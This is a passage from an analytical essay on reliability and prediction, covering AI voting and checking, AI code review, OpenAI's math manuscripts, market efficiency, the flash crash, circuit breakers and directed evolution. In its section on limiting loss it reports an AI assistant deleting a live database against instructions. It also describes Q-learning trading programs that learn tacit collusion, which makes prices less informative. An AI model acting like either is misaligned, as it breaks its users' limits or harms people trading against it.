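Several systems can also do the same job, with the majority answer used as the result. If three independent systems are each right 90% of the time, all three are right in 72.9% of cases and exactly two in 24.3%, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. With five such systems, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, voting helps only if each system is right more than half the time. For example, if three systems are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

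Shared causes of failure can remove most of this gain. Suppose that every unit gets the same 5% of questions wrong, and that each also makes independent errors that bring its total error rate to 10%. The majority of three is then right only 94.2% of the time, and adding more units can't raise this above 95%. The missing sealing rings on the Lockheed airliner were one such shared cause.

AI systems may share many of their blind spots. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, and measured how often two reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper. The overlap was 20.9% between AI reviewers but only 3.4% between human ones. Two reviewers may agree because both noticed a real flaw, but the higher overlap still means that a second AI reviewer adds less than a second human would. A human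 and an AI overlapped by only 5.1%, so a mixed panel keeps most of the benefit of a second reviewer.

### Long chains

If a single mistake ruins a 100-step task, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, completes the task only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete it 90% of the time, the system would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

Checking each step helps a great deal. If a perfect checker looks only at the finished work and the system starts over after each failure, a success takes about 273 steps on average. If the checker looks at every step and the system repeats only the bad ones, a success takes about 101 steps, but 101 checks instead of about three. Even a checker that misses one bad step in ten raises the success rate from 37% to 90%.

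This works only if someone can judge each step as the system takes it. A poor decision about how to store customers' records may look harmless at step 5 and cause trouble at step 80. The 37% figure is too low for a system that corrects its own mistakes and too high for one whose first mistake leads to others.

### At least once or every time

If a system succeeds on 80% of attempts, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed 99.97% of the time (1 − 0.2⁵), but all five will succeed only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). AI researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed pass^k.

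A chemist looking for a new catalyst needs only one of five candidates to work, provided that a test shows which one it is. Biochemists improve enzymes in much the same way, by making many variants and keeping the best. If each attempt independently has an 80% chance of success, at least one of five will succeed 99.97% of the time. That is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt succeeded, although a majority vote among the five would still be right 94% of the time. An AI that handles refunds has to be right every time, because a customer who wrongly gets nothing isn't helped by four other customers getting their money.

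These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance. But a system with an average of 80% might instead always succeed at four-fifths of its tasks and never at the rest:

| Five attempts at one task | Each attempt succeeds 80% of the time | The system always succeeds at 80% of tasks and never at the others |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 99.97% | 80% |
| Five successes | 33% | 80% |

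The average hides the difference, as it did for the self-driving cars that shared an average of 62.5%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes separate measures of consistency for AI agents, which are AIs that take actions such as running programs or buying things. Retrying a task the system can never do wastes money, so it is better to give that task to a person.

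### Limiting the loss

Many failures are acceptable if each does little harm and a success is valuable enough. Suppose an attempt costs €1 and has a 1% chance of earning €200. It loses money 99 times out of 100 but gains €1 on average. The person making the attempts still needs enough money to survive a losing streak. Someone who starts with €100 has a 37% chance of losing it all before the first success, but with €500 the chance is below 1%.

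The opposite arrangement, with frequent small gains and a rare large loss, is more dangerous. It can be profitable if someone knows the size of the loss and can afford it, which is how insurers make money. But suppose a business earns €3 from each transaction, with a 1% chance each time of an accident that destroys it. Larger profits don't help if the accident destroys those as well. After 100 transactions, 37% of such businesses would still have a spotless record and might look safe, but less than 1% would survive 500.

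Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a good average.

Bounded loss means that the worst single failure can do at most a known amount of damage. For many tasks, a company can achieve this by giving an agent a spending limit or having it work on a copy of the data. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. If the assistant had been working on a copy, the only loss would have been the time needed to make another.

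Limiting the loss from each failure does not limit the total loss. A thousand agents that can each spend €100 could lose €100,000 if they all have the same fault. Some losses are also hard to limit in advance, such as the harm from publishing private medical records, which nobody can make secret again.

### Assisting a person and acting alone

An AI that assists a person can be useful even if most of its attempts fail. Suppose a clerk needs six minutes to write a reply to a customer and one minute to check a draft from an AI. If the draft is good, she sends it. If not, she writes the reply herself. If 80% of the drafts are good, a reply takes her 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.2 minutes on average. The drafts save her time as long as more than one in six is good, because the success rate only has to exceed the checking time divided by the writing time.

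The AI could instead send its replies without her. This saves the 2.2 minutes but lets every bad reply through, so it is worthwhile only if a bad reply causes less than 11 minutes of trouble on average (2.2/0.2). If 99% of the replies are good, the limit rises to 106 minutes. An occasional clumsy sentence causes far less trouble than that, but a promise that the company has to honour in court causes more. A system that acts alone therefore needs either a very high success rate or a low limit on the harm a failure can do, and in a long task it has to get many steps right in a row.

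The clerk's arithmetic depends on her catching every bad draft. If 99 drafts out of 100 are good, she may stop reading carefully and approve them all. An AI that was meant to assist her would then, in practice, be acting alone.

### Software that fewer people read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests that each engineer completed.

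The company reached its goal after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Other things also changed in those months, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same month. By this more cautious estimate, AI multiplied output by about 1.5. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

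Reviewing did not keep pace:

| | Early period | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers who review, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, because their share nearly tripled while the total more than tripled. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than comparable ones by the same developer.

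He and colleagues conclude that human attention became the bottleneck, and that the company overcame it mostly by automating code review. They found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and fixes did not follow AI-written changes unusually often. These results are encouraging, but someone has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and fewer people were looking. He and colleagues also warn that their measures miss many defects, as well as code that works now but will be hard to maintain. Nobody knows what fraction of bad code the automated reviewers pass, so it is too early to say whether the company lost a safeguard by automating review.

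Steps other than checking can also hold up output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They estimate that successive generations of AI tools raised coding activity by 40%, then 140% and finally 180% in total. Software releases increased much less. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not rise.

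They attribute the gap to work that people still do, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 is low. To see what it implies, suppose that output depends equally on an AI part A and a human part H, both of which start at 1:

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. Multiplying A by 2.8 (a 180% increase) raises output by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of A would raise output by no more than 26% unless people did more too. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the example shows how a large increase in coding can produce a small increase in finished software.

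The human part includes deciding what to build, as well as reviewing and testing it. A reviewer can confirm that an app works without finding out whether anybody wants it. The flat usage figures suggest that some of the new apps were not worth much to anyone.

### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematics should suit an unreliable AI, because a correct proof is valuable however many attempts came before it, and a computer can sometimes check it. In the programming language Lean, for example, a computer can verify every step of a proof. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues propose such formal proofs as a remedy for the unreliability of language models.

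Without formal proofs, even specialists can judge a solution too generously. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof, and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, the company first claimed six correct solutions and then withdrew one. Quartz (2026) reported that in August OpenAI published solutions to ten older problems, this time with Lean proofs of them all.

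On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. A day later, the company withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and the other two relied on the same construction, so their failures were not independent. Reports differ on whether OpenAI or outside experts found the error. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

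Nobody outside the company can work out the model's success rate from these numbers. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this leaves out correct results that seemed minor and includes any that turn out to be wrong. In August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten solutions but did not say how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. If it had solved one problem in ten at that price, each solution would have cost up to $20,000, including failed attempts.

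The attempts took little effort compared with the checking. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result in October took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Mathematicians can take months to confirm a major proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven of interest, only one of which had a Lean proof. OpenAI paid for the attempts, but outside mathematicians had to do much of the checking in their own time, so publishing a manuscript could make sense for the company even if reading it was not worth a mathematician's time.

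Machine checking doesn't have to be slow. OpenAI's model had already produced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said finding the solution took about 88 hours, and translating it into Lean and verifying it took another 17.

But Lean verifies only the proof that someone has written in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes and the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So a person still has to confirm that the Lean code states the right theorem and that the paper explains the same argument. Lean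 also can't check whether a result is new or whether its paper credits earlier work. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

Experts' time is limited, so more attempts do not by themselves produce more knowledge. If mathematicians can check 100 manuscripts a year and 20% of the manuscripts they receive are correct, they will confirm 20 results a year whether an AI writes 100 manuscripts or 10,000. An automatic filter that passed all the correct manuscripts and 5% of the others would raise that to 83, provided there were enough manuscripts to choose from. Lean is a stricter filter because it also holds back correct proofs that nobody has translated into Lean yet, but those can follow later. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts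 with Lean proofs first.

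## Evidence from markets

Nobody can check a share's price against a correct one, as Lean checks a proof, or reliably predict next month's price, but millions of people still keep their pensions in shares. Pattern predictions, in Hayek's sense, are often easy to make. For example, if frost destroys part of Brazil's coffee crop, coffee will become more expensive. Daily price changes are much harder to predict, partly because so many people try to predict them and trade on their predictions.

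### Why price changes are hard to predict

In *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965, reprinted in 2015), the economist Paul Samuelson explained how trading can make price changes unpredictable. Suppose traders are buying and selling wheat for delivery in September. A tonne will be worth €200 if it rains in July and €300 if it doesn't. Both are equally likely, so it will be worth €250 on average. If the price is €240, traders can expect to gain €10 a tonne by buying, and they keep buying until the price reaches €250. In July the price will rise or fall by €50, but nobody can predict which. If a forecast in June raises the chance of rain to 70%, the price drops to €230 at once, and anyone who reads the forecast a day later is too late to profit from it.

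In general, let S be the value at delivery and let Iₜ be everything traders know on day t. If the price on that day is their best estimate, Fₜ = E[S | Iₜ], then

E[Fₜ₊₁ − Fₜ | Iₜ] = 0

If traders expected tomorrow's estimate to be higher than today's, they would already have raised today's, so the expected change is zero. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. Samuelson also covers prices that rise at a constant average rate. His result concerns only the expected change, so other features of the price may be predictable. For example, the wheat traders know that a change of €50 is coming and roughly when.

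When traders exploit a pattern in market prices, they move the price until the pattern disappears. This is a good sign, because the price then reflects what the traders knew. A baker can use the wheat price to plan her autumn without studying the weather.

The argument requires that traders can act on bad news as easily as on good news. To act on bad news, they sell short, which means borrowing a share, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. *A simple counter example to the random walk theory* points out that, under the New York Stock Exchange's rules at the time, the lender of the share kept the money from the sale and paid no interest on it. A short seller therefore made a profit only if the share's total return was negative. If everyone expected a share to return 2% in a year when savings accounts paid 6%, the share was overpriced, but short sellers would still have lost money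 on it.

### When prices move too much

A well-informed market would produce unpredictable price changes, but a price that moved for no reason would be just as hard to predict from its history. Economists therefore need evidence other than unpredictability to tell whether prices reflect what people know.

Robert Shiller found one. If a share's price P is the best estimate of P*, the present value of the dividends that the company will actually pay, then the errors are unrelated to the estimate and

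variance of P* = variance of P + variance of the errors

Prices should vary less than the values they estimate. If temperatures in a city stay between 0 and 30 degrees and a forecaster's predictions range from −20 to 50, we can tell that her method is flawed without checking any single forecast. Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, found that share prices over the previous century were five to thirteen times as volatile as news about dividends could explain.

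The finding does not prove that investors were foolish. The present value of dividends also depends on interest rates, so large changes in expected rates might explain some of the movement. Other economists found statistical biases in the test, although tests designed to avoid them still found too much volatility. Shiller wrote in 2003 that the evidence seems to imply, at least to some observers, that prices change because of "animal spirits" or mass psychology.

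The Nasdaq index, made up mostly of technology shares, more than tripled in the last years of the twentieth century, then fell by 75% in two years. Traders who recognise a bubble may not be able to profit from it. Suppose a trader sells an index short after it has risen from 100 to 200, and it eventually falls to 75. If it reaches 300 first, she has to find money to cover a loss equal to half the value of what she sold, and she may go bankrupt before the fall. Samuelson's traders can correct every wrong price only if they can hold their positions long enough.

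### Random traders

Prices can therefore be wrong for years even when many traders are clever. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) suggested that traders don't need to be clever at all. Gode and Sunder replaced people with programs that made random bids and offers. According to Ladley's review of such research, they compared these markets with ones where graduate business students traded.

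The programs traded in a double auction, in which buyers can bid and sellers can name a price at any time, and a trade occurs when a bid meets an asking price. Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders obtain. Suppose three buyers value an item at €10, €9 and €3, and three sellers have costs of €4, €5 and €11. The best outcome is for the first two buyers to trade with the first two sellers, for a total gain of €19 − €9 = €10. If the programs ignore these values and costs, all six may trade, for a total gain of €22 − €20 = €2 and an efficiency of 20%.

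Gode and Sunder then added a budget constraint, which forbade their programs to buy above their value or sell below their cost. In the example, the €3 buyer and the €11 seller can no longer trade, so random bidding produces the best outcome. In the experiment, the constraint raised efficiency close to 100%, while the unconstrained programs did not trade efficiently. Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, not from the traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

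Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that Gode and Sunder's "budget constraint" really describes traders who refuse any deal that would leave them worse off, which economists call individual rationality. A real budget stops a buyer from spending money she doesn't have, but it does not stop a rich buyer from paying €50 for something she values at €10. To enforce Gode and Sunder's rule, market organisers would have to question buyers about their values, search them for extra cash and confiscate it. The constraint is part of the traders' behaviour, so the experiment can't show that rules alone are enough.

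They also reject Gode and Sunder's claim that prices settled down. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with the constrained random programs and 1.70 with people. It was 1.74 with a program that used past bids and trades to estimate which offers others would accept. So stable prices seem to require only a little learning.

The evidence still supports a more modest claim, that markets can reach an efficient outcome even if traders do not predict anything or try to get the best deal, as long as they refuse losing ones. Gjerstad and Shachat themselves cite a 1975 proof that this holds for random proposals, provided that trades do not affect outsiders. List and Millimet's *The Market* provides some evidence from real people. They ran bargaining markets at a shopping mall with more than 380 people aged 6 to 18. Trading settled where supply meets demand even when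 all the buyers had failed a test of consistent preferences, though such buyers can still recognise a bad deal.

Bad deals are harder to refuse when nobody is sure what the goods are worth. A buyer knows how much she would enjoy a chair, but the value of a share depends on future profits, and each trader knows only part of what determines those. Goeree and Zhang (2012) found in *Inefficient Markets* that adding such a common value to an experimental market lowered efficiency by 28% on average. Sunder also became more cautious, limiting the claim to "classical conditions" in *Markets as Artifacts* (2002) and writing in *The importance of structural rationality* (2023) that some market outcomes are robust while others are sensitive to traders' intelligence.

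### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. A program that ignored prices was trading in the market that day. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

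Prices were already falling because of worries about European debt. The trouble began with the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies:

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, sold about 2,000 contracts that they had recently bought, and the price fell about 3% |
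| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders passed more than 27,000 contracts back and forth but added only about 200 to their holdings, and the price fell another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds |
| About 3:00 | Most shares were back at reasonable prices |

The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This rule assumes that heavy trading means plenty of buyers. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 50,000, it sells 4,500, even if no new buyer has arrived. The program sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. An earlier sale by the same fund took more than five hours to reach that number, because people and programs that considered price and time handled it. In its first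 13 minutes, up to 2:45, the program sold about 35,000 contracts. Long-term investors together sold about 30,000 more than they bought in that time, so the fund's sales alone could account for the imbalance.

In the 2010 flash crash, the E-Mini lost 5.1% in 13 minutes and gained 6.4% in the next 23. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, though they made it worse. They often take the last contracts available at a good price just before it moves, which leaves slower traders with a worse one. This has little effect on where prices go on a calm day, but it sped up the fall when prices were already dropping.

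A second crisis began in individual shares when the first was nearly over. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programs that stopped trading if prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was wrong. Each stop was a sensible precaution for the firm, but so many firms stopped or cut back at once that some shares had almost no buyers. Exchange rules required market makers to keep offering some price, so they had left offers to buy for a penny or sell for $100,000, which they never expected anyone to accept. Automatic orders to trade at any price then went through at those prices.

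Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their earlier price. But more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from it, and the exchanges agreed that evening to cancel them. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* gives the final count as 20,761 trades in 326 securities. The market stayed in control if the target set is "no lasting damage to the market as a whole", since the main indices closed only about 3% down. But if the target set also requires that nobody sells a good share for a penny, the market was out of control until people reversed the trades by hand.

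Reversing trades also creates problems. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but someone who had sold it for $17 did not, because that was only 57.5% off. An SEC order in the Federal Register, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010), acknowledges that the process was not clear or transparent enough. Firms also told the regulators that they were cautious during the crash partly because they feared exchanges would cancel some of their trades. If a firm buys a share cheaply and sells it again, and the exchange then cancels only the purchase, the firm owes a share it doesn't have. The prospect of cancellations may therefore have deterred some buyers who could have kept prices from falling far enough to require them.

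### Trading halts

The E-Mini began to recover soon after its five-second pause. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets. Kirilenko and colleagues also favour short pauses, because traders then have to place their orders together when the market reopens instead of racing one another. This explanation is plausible and fits the timing, but nobody can test whether buyers would have returned without the pause.

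China's experience in January 2016 was less encouraging. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) describes a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the market fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7%. The CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies fell by 7% on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the trading day lasted 29 minutes. The regulator then suspended the rule. Its spokesman said the rule was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good.

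CISI's *Circuit breakers* explains that a visible limit can give people a reason to sell. Suppose the market is down 4%, and a shareholder thinks she could get 100 yuan more for her shares by waiting until the afternoon. If the market closes first, she will miss a payment and owe a 500 yuan penalty. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a closure is below one in six (100/600). If she thinks it is higher, she sells now. Her sale pushes the market a little closer to the limit, and others who were willing to wait may change their minds. The 15-minute pause made this worse, because when trading resumed everybody knew that a further fall of about two points would close the market. The American thresholds are further apart, at 7%, 13% and 20%.

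Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, show that it can arise in a model where investors know the rule and plan around it. As the market approaches the limit, prices swing more widely and trading increases, which makes a halt more likely. In their model, halts can leave investors better or worse off overall. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts on the two days in 2016 failed to steady the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility.

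Two days in one country are little evidence against trading halts in general, especially as individual investors dominate China's market. Hardly anyone would rush to sell shares to avoid a five-second pause like Chicago's, but being unable to sell until the next day can be expensive. A halt is therefore less likely to cause the panic it is meant to stop if it is short, or if people have little chance to act before it.

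### Linked losses in 2008

Pausing trading and canceling trades can undo a pricing mistake that lasts for minutes, but they could not have undone the 2008 financial crisis, in which borrowers failed to repay real debts. Regulators had tried to prevent such a crisis mainly by limiting each bank's risks. In particular, they required each bank to have enough capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts.

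A simplified example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose every bank has €100 of assets and €5 of capital, and must keep capital of at least 5% of its assets. If the assets lose 1% of their value, each bank has €99 of assets and €4 of capital. It may then hold only €80 of assets, so it has to sell €19 worth and repay some of its debts. If only one bank does this, others can buy the assets and the rule has worked. But if all the banks hold similar assets and sell them together, prices fall further. Another 1% fall leaves each bank with €79.20 of assets and €3.20 of capital, and it must sell another €15.20 worth.

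Each bank is following a rule that would protect it if it were alone, but the sales that follow hurt all the others. Stricter limits reduce these sales but don't stop them from hurting other banks. A bank that starts with €10 of capital and a 10% requirement, for example, has to sell only €9 of assets after the first loss.

Before 2008, banks and investment funds around the world had bought securities backed by thousands of American mortgages. If borrowers had defaulted independently, the losses would have been about as steady as a casino's takings. But house prices fell across most of the country, so borrowers in many cities defaulted at once. American International Group (AIG), a large insurer, had promised to compensate many banks for losses on such securities. The claims arrived together, and in September 2008 the American government had to rescue AIG with a loan of up to $85 billion.

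Losses also spread to firms that had no mortgages. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. A day later, the Reserve Primary Fund, which people had treated as nearly as safe as a bank account, announced that its one-dollar shares were worth 97 cents because it had lent money to Lehman. Investors then pulled money out of similar funds, including some that had lent Lehman nothing, and ordinary companies that borrowed from those funds found it harder to get short-term loans. A supervisor who looked at only one of those companies would have seen nothing wrong, and could have seen the danger only by asking what would happen if all the firms suffered the same loss in the same week.

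### Trading programs that learn

Trading programs may become linked by learning in the same market, even without the shared assets and debts that linked firms in 2008. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies this in a simulated market where a few traders have private information about an asset's value. The more heavily they trade on that information, the more the price moves and reveals what they know. If they all trade cautiously, they can keep more of the profit, but each is tempted to trade more than the others.

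Dou and colleagues gave the informed traders' job to programs that use Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Such a program keeps a score, Q, for each action in each situation, and updates it after every round:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight given to the future. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have if they had competed. In an earlier version of the work, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023) describe two ways this can happen.

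The threat of punishment can keep the programs cautious. Suppose each program earns 8 per round if all are cautious and 5 if all are aggressive, while a program that is aggressive alone earns 12. The programs see only prices, but an unusual price suggests that one of them has turned aggressive, and the others then do the same. If they stay aggressive permanently, the first program to switch earns 12 once and 5 in every later round. Let δ be the weight a program gives to the next round's earnings relative to the current round's. Staying cautious is better if 8/(1 − δ) > 12 + 5δ/(1 − δ), which is true when δ is above 4/7 (about 0.57).

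The other is a bias in learning, which requires no threat. Suppose a program correctly scores aggressive trading at 12 and cautious trading at 8, ignoring later rounds, and α is 0.1. One unlucky aggressive trade that loses 40 lowers its score to 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 40 = 6.8. The program now switches to cautious trading and, if it has mostly stopped experimenting, may never make the aggressive trades that would correct the score. A lucky trade would have made the score too high, but the program would have kept trading aggressively, and the later results would have corrected the error. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and programs with the same bias can all end up trading cautiously.

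Dou and colleagues found that this behaviour makes prices less informative. An outsider might not notice, since price changes could remain hard to predict even while prices reflected less of what the best-informed traders knew.

Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that "collusion" normally means a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper itself states that there was no agreement, communication or intent. He is right about ordinary usage, but the extra profits are the same whatever they are called, and investors on the other side of the trades pay for them.

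It is less clear whether any of this happens outside simulations. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, notes that it concerns programs whose learning has stabilised in a game that repeats forever. Real markets may change before learning stabilises, and real firms use different methods and replace them often. If such behaviour did appear, investigators would find no incriminating messages between firms. They would have to show that profits were higher than competition would allow, which would require a good estimate of what competing traders would have earned.

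## Evidence from evolution

A population of living things can adapt even if none of its members learns, because offspring vary and some leave more descendants than others. Nobody can predict which mutation will happen in which cell, but people have used evolution to make better enzymes and have forecast parts of its course. However, some of the best drugs have stopped working because resistance to them evolved.

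### Breeding an enzyme

Subtilisin E is a bacterial enzyme that cuts up proteins. Chemists wanted to use such enzymes in solvents like dimethylformamide (DMF), which dissolve many substances that water does not. But according to *From Protein Engineering to Immobilization*, these solvents interact with the enzyme and the water around it and drastically reduce its activity. In the early 1990s, nobody understood enzymes well enough to calculate which changes to the enzyme would prevent this loss.

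Keqin Chen and Frances Arnold of the California Institute of Technology found some in 1993 without calculating them. Their method, directed evolution, repeats four steps:

1. Copy the enzyme's gene carelessly, so that the copies contain random errors.
2. Put the copies into bacteria, each of which then makes its own version of the enzyme.
3. Grow the bacteria on plates that contain milk protein and DMF, and look for the colonies with the largest clear rings, where the enzyme has digested the protein.
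4. Take the gene from the best colony and start again.

Chen and Arnold began with a version of the enzyme that already had four useful changes, and three rounds added six more. In 60% DMF, the final enzyme broke down a test molecule 256 times as efficiently as the natural one. If the ten changes had contributed equally, each would have multiplied the efficiency by only about 1.74.

The method depends on such small steps. Subtilisin E is a chain of 275 amino acids, each of 20 possible kinds, so there are 5,225 ways to change one of them and more than 10³⁰ ways to change ten. Screening a few thousand colonies can find a useful single change. If two changes helped only in combination, the experimenters would have had to find one pair among 13.6 million.

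Chen and Arnold had to expect that some single mutations would help and that the size of a ring was a good measure of what they wanted, but they did not have to predict which mutation would work. A failed variant wasted one colony on a plate, and they could check it at a glance.

Arnold later summed up the main danger as "you get what you screen for". Selecting for one trait can also change others, as dairy farmers discovered when cows bred for more milk became less fertile. *Optimal evolutionary control for artificial selection on molecular phenotypes* (2019) treats this as a problem in feedback control. Breeders should measure several traits and counteract unwanted changes, and they may gain more in the long run by accepting a smaller gain now. But enzyme makers don't always face a trade-off. *Design of Stable α-Helical Peptides and Thermostable Proteins in Biotechnology and Biomedicine*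 describes a heat-resistant version of subtilisin E that was also 15 times as active as the natural enzyme at 37 degrees.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski put the same strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* into twelve flasks to see how far evolution would repeat itself. Every day, his team moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations (log₂ 100). Every 500 generations, the team freezes a sample of each population so that it can later restart evolution from that point.

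Much of what followed was the same in all twelve. The cells grew faster than their ancestor, became larger and lost the ability to feed on ribose, a sugar that was not in the flasks. In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski showed that average fitness, the growth rate in competition with the ancestor, follows a simple curve:

w = (1 + bt)^a

Here t is the number of generations, and a and b are constants. The curve fitted to the first 20,000 generations closely predicted the average at generation 50,000, when the bacteria were growing about 70% faster than their ancestor.

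The curve did not predict the largest change. The flasks had always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. After 15 years, the bacteria in one flask began to eat it. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that this was still the only such population after 30 years. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015) describes how the citrate eaters then lived alongside the other bacteria in that flask for more than 10,000 generations, until the others died out.

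The change might have come from one very rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations in that flask. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations in 2008 by restarting evolution from frozen samples. They found no citrate eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced new ones, so some change by about generation 20,000 had made the step possible. The step was still rare, and someone who knew it was possible could not have predicted when it would happen.

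Leon and colleagues argue that the wait was long partly because a population had to keep its potential to use citrate until competition subsided.

The microbiologists Scott Minnich and Carolyn Hovde doubt that history mattered so much. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025), they return to what the single case in Lenski's flasks shows about chance. In 2016 their group grew *E. coli* with citrate as the main food and obtained citrate eaters within 100 generations. These experiments show that an experimenter who controls the conditions can make a rare event much more likely. They do not contradict the replays, because they changed the food and therefore the advantage of eating citrate.

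Some biologists think evolution is predictable far beyond the laboratory. *Evolution*, a 2010 essay, points to features that evolved more than once, such as the whip-like motors that arose independently in two very different groups of microbes. A list of such cases is weak evidence by itself, because it leaves out everything that evolved only once. Lenski's team, by contrast, could count the flasks in which a change did not occur. Another bacterial experiment, reported in *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion*, found both extreme repetition and frequent dependence on earlier mutations, so evolution is unlikely to be predictable in every case or unpredictable in every case.

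### Forecasting influenza

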